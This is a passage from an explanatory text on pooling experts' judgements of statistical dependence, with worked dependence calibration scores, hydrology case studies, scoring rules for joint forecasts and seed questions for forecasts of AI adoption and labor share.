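Analysts often avoid the choice between pools by taking the median of respondents' answers at each percentile, separately for adoption and labor share. This gives a reasonable marginal for each indicator but no information about how the two are related, because every median would stay the same if the analyst shuffled the labor-share answers among the respondents.

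Weather forecasters have faced the same problem. *Generating Synthetic Rainfall Fields by R-vine Copulas Applied to Seamless Probabilistic Predictions* (2024) describes a model that corrects rainfall probabilities separately at each point on a map and so loses the correlations between places. The usual remedies draw values from the corrected forecasts and reorder them so that their ranks follow a template, such as the original model runs or past weather. An analyst with AI forecasts has no such template unless the experts answered questions about dependence. Publishing each respondent's answers together, instead of only the medians, would at least preserve how the answers correlate across respondents.

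Research on copulas and experts often concerns a separate question, whether different experts make the same errors about one quantity. Mitchell (2013), in *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools*, uses a copula to account for this dependence when combining forecasts, and says that earlier methods had essentially ignored it. Two economists who rely on the same working paper provide less information than two who don't. But a copula that joins their errors about labor share doesn't show how labor share is related to adoption. Modelling shared errors may not help much in practice, since Save applied such a model to 47 studies and found that most of the improvement came from correcting individual experts' biases.

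### Averaging more judges and choosing better ones

Averaging correlations is a sensible method if the analyst wants a typical expert's view of a link. Winkler and Clemen tested it in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* and found that the average error fell as they added judges, though each additional judge helped less. The accuracy of the averages also varied much less with more judges. The greatest improvement came from averaging only the judges who did particularly well individually.

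As with the Babson students' answers about the stock indexes, averaging does not remove errors that judges share. Suppose each judge's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.30 and a shared error that makes it 0.10 too low on average. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.32 for one judge, 0.17 for the average of five and 0.12 for the average of twenty. Adding judges cannot reduce this error below 0.10. The shared error may well be larger for AI adoption and labor share, because economists have little data and read many of the same papers.

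Choosing the best judges requires questions with known answers, and some judges will do well on those by luck. Selection therefore usually helps less on new questions than on the ones used to choose the judges. The answers for AI indicators in 2030 are not yet known, so the analyst has to select judges on other questions and hope that their skill carries over.

### The dependence calibration score

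To weight experts by their skill, the analyst needs a measure of how close their correlations are to the right ones. Morales-Nápoles and Worm proposed the dependence calibration score for this in 2013. The analyst asks about quantities whose correlations can be calculated from data that the experts have not seen, then compares each expert's copula with the copula from the data. If both are normal copulas, with correlation tables Rₑ for the expert and R₀ for the data, the score is

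d = 1 − √(1 − |R₀|^¼ |Rₑ|^¼ / |½R₀ + ½Rₑ|^½),

in the form that Rongen and colleagues give. The vertical bars denote a determinant, which for two indicators is 1 − r². The outer square root is the Hellinger distance, the same distance as in the Alabama experiment, which measures how little two distributions overlap. An expert who gives exactly the right table scores 1.

Suppose the data show a correlation of −0.5 and an expert answers zero. The determinants of the two correlation tables are 0.75 and 1. The average of the tables has a correlation of −0.25 and a determinant of 0.9375. The fraction is 0.931/0.968, or 0.961, so the distance is √(1 − 0.961), or 0.20, and the score is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

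| Expert's correlation when the data show −0.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| +0.5 | 0.63 |

The review by Werner and colleagues misprints the formula, giving the average of the two determinants instead of the determinant of the average table, so analysts should not copy it. Under the misprinted formula, an expert who answered +0.5 when the true correlation was −0.5 would get a perfect score, because the determinant of a two-variable table, 1 − r², ignores the sign of the correlation r. Determinants alone are also a poor measure, because very different tables can have similar determinants. Morales Nápoles shows in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence* that a table with correlations of 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80 has almost the same determinant as one with correlations of 0, 0 and −0.99.

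Analysts also have to allow for two features of the score. It drops steeply when an expert overstates a strong relationship. If the true correlation is 0.9, an answer of 0.8 scores 0.83, but an answer of 0.999 scores 0.25, although both are off by about 0.1. Scores also fall as the number of indicators grows. An expert with two indicators can get the sign wrong and still score 0.63, whereas the best of the seven flood specialists who judged tributaries of the Meuse scored 0.44 on nine of them. A score therefore means little without a benchmark. Rongen and colleagues generated random tables with no negative links and found that 95% of them scored below 0.15. All seven specialists scored higher than that, though people who know the river should easily do better than random tables.

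Averaging the specialists' judgements worked well for the tributaries. The specialists' individual scores averaged 0.32, while the average of their tables scored 0.44, about the same as the best specialist. Weighting the specialists by their scores made no difference. Averaging only the two highest scorers' tables gave 0.47, but Rongen and colleagues chose those two with the same data they used for scoring.

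Rongen and colleagues also searched for the weights that would have produced the highest possible score, 0.51. Those weights gave a large share to the lowest-scoring expert, whose overestimates of the correlations offset the underestimates of several others. An expert's own accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to what that expert adds to a group. Weighting would still have helped if one of the group had been very inaccurate, as they found when they added an invented expert with a low score.

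### Good judges of single quantities

Cooke's Classical Model is a standard way to test experts' judgements of single quantities. Experts give quantiles for seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. They get more weight if the answers fall between their quantiles as often as the quantiles imply and if their ranges are narrow. It would be convenient if the same weights worked for judgements of dependence.

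Morales-Nápoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017), in *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement for Risk Assessment*, tested judgements of dependence from eight specialists in hydrology, climate and weather. For showers at two Dutch weather stations, Rotterdam and De Bilt, they asked what percentage of the longest 5% were also in the top 5% for amount of rain. They asked the same about showers shorter than the median.

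Expert 7 did best on the single quantities and received about two thirds of the weight under Cooke's method. On the dependence questions, the same expert came sixth of eight for long showers and tied for last for short ones. Expert 3, who was second best on single quantities, gave the best answer about long showers. The group's answer with Cooke's weights was 30%, about half the true figure.

Weighting the experts equally gave rank correlations between rain amount and duration of 0.26 and 0.33, depending on the question, while the data showed 0.62. Weighting them by their dependence calibration scores gave 0.58 and 0.61.

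That is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence for performance weighting than it seems. The weighted combination scored exactly as well as the best single expert on each question, which suggests that the weighting had picked that expert using the same answers on which it was then tested. The paper nonetheless says that such combinations typically outperform individuals. The best expert also differed between questions. Expert 3 was best on the question about long showers but fifth on the one about short showers, while Expert 5 was best on short showers but third on long ones. An analyst who used one question to choose an expert would have done much worse on the other.

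The tributary study found a similarly weak link between skill at assessing single quantities and skill at assessing dependence. The rank correlation between the seven specialists' scores on the two was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few people. One specialist ranked second from last on single quantities but second on dependence.

These studies are small, and the three that applied the Hellinger distance to experts' judgements, including the Alabama experiment, had 14, eight and seven participants. For judgements of single quantities, Nane and Cooke could check 6,761 forecasts against known answers, and *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) used 6,864 from 49 studies. Researchers still don't know whether experts can recognize asymmetric dependence, such as a link that is strong only at high values, or how to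 combine experts who disagree about it. Morales Nápoles lists both as open questions.

### Scoring joint forecasts

The dependence calibration score compares an expert's correlations with correlations from data. Scoring rules instead compare a joint forecast with what happened. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty by giving experts their best expected score when they report what they believe. Nane and Cooke distinguish this from rewarding quality, since an honest expert may still know little.

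The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the combination that occurred, so higher is better. It is minus infinity if the expert gave that combination zero density, and it can be calculated only if the forecast is a complete density.

The energy score needs only simulated futures. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, it is

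E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two points. It measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, with a correction for spread, and lower is better. The analyst has to put the indicators on a common scale first, or adoption, which varies by tens of points, will swamp labor share.

For each pair of indicators, the variogram score takes the gap between the two outcomes (usually its square root), subtracts the average of the same quantity across the forecast's futures, and squares the result. It is more sensitive to dependence, but it cannot detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount on every indicator, because such an error leaves the gaps unchanged.

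The table shows how much worse a wrong forecast does on average when the true correlation between two indicators is −0.5. All the forecasts have a normal copula and the correct marginals, on a standard normal scale.

| Forecast correlation | Logarithmic score (points lost) | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.9% worse | 5% worse |
| +0.5 | 0.67 | 3.4% worse | 32% worse |

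Getting the sign of the relationship wrong worsens an expert's energy score by only 3.4%. An error in the marginals would usually worsen it far more, so an analyst who wants to reward experts for judging dependence shouldn't rely on this score alone.

A more serious limitation of all three rules is that a forecast for the end of 2030 has only one outcome. Suppose adoption ends at the economist's 0.9 quantile and labor share at her 0.1 quantile. This is only modest evidence of a negative relationship, because it is twice as probable in a normal copula with a correlation of −0.5 as under independence. Someone who considered the two equally plausible should now favor the negative correlation by two to one.

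If the true correlation is −0.5, a forecast with that correlation scores better than a forecast of independence by an average of 0.14 per outcome on the logarithmic score. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct forecast require a total difference of 3.0, or about 21 independent outcomes. Distinguishing −0.5 from −0.25 with the same confidence takes about 67 outcomes. Adding more countries in 2030 helps less than adding the same number of independent outcomes, because one surprise about AI systems would affect all the countries.

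The logarithmic score separates experts sharply when they are tested on many outcomes. Rongen and colleagues tested specialists on 106 floods, and the best specialist's table scored 28 points higher than the next best. This means the observed floods were more than a trillion times as probable under the best table. They decided against using these probabilities as weights because one specialist would have received nearly all the weight.

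### Seed questions for AI indicators

Seed questions about dependence would have to come from data that exist or will exist soon. Rongen and colleagues advise keeping seed questions as close as possible to the questions of interest. There are four obvious sources, but none closely matches the dependence between US adoption and labor share in 2030.

An analyst could test experts on cross-country data, which are easy to get, by asking for the rank correlation between AI use by firms and labor share across the 38 OECD countries. But experts who know which countries have strong unions or large oil industries would do well without knowing anything about AI. The reference value is also uncertain, because with 38 countries a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16. An expert who knew the underlying relationship exactly would still appear to be off by about 0.13 on average, while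 the average error of the Babson College students was only 0.24.

Quarterly changes in national series give far more observations. The United States has almost 80 years of quarterly figures for labor share and output, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.06. But these changes measure how labor share moves over the business cycle, and an expert who judges those movements well can still misjudge the effect of a decade of automation. For AI adoption, the current Census question has produced at most three quarterly changes.

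Seed questions about past technologies come closest to the mechanism that experts must judge for AI. For example, the analyst could compare growth in computer spending between 1995 and 2015 with the change in labor share across sixty industries. The precipitation study suggests how to use such data. Its experts answered the same dependence questions about 1975 to 2013, for which the analysts knew the answers, and about 2015 to 2053, for which nobody did. Here the seed question would be about computers and the target question about AI. However, specialists may remember published estimates instead of judging, and even a perfect record on computers would not show that an expert can judge a technology that might also do the new jobs it creates.

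Questions that resolve within a year would avoid the memory problem. For example, the analyst could ask experts in October 2026 for the rank correlation, across the 50 states, between the rise in AI use and the change in employment over the next six months. But the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the changes would be small and noisy. Six months is also too short for firms to reorganize their work, the effect that matters most for 2030.

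A mixture of these sources would probably be better than any one of them, particularly if the analyst reports how each expert did on each kind. An expert who does well on past technologies and badly on the business cycle may still be the one to ask about 2030. Save notes that studies of single quantities often have fewer than 15 test questions because experts' time is expensive. Experts who have already spent hours on marginals and correlations are unlikely to answer more than that about dependence, so any weights derived from their answers will be rough. A cautious default would be to weight the experts equally and exclude only those who do no better than random answers.

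### How studies report what they did

The published record gives little guidance on which of these methods analysts prefer. In the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, about 37% do not describe how the analysts combined the experts' judgements. Performance-based weights account for 22% and equal weights for 19%. (These percentages fit a total of 59 entries, probably because some studies elicited more than one kind of dependence.)

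The number of experts is often unclear too. About a third of the entries list the number only as several, and 22% had fewer than five. Only 15% had between five and ten, the range that guidance recommends for single quantities. If such a study reported a correlation of −0.54 for economists A and B, a reader could not tell whether it came from a link they believed in or only from their disagreement about AI.
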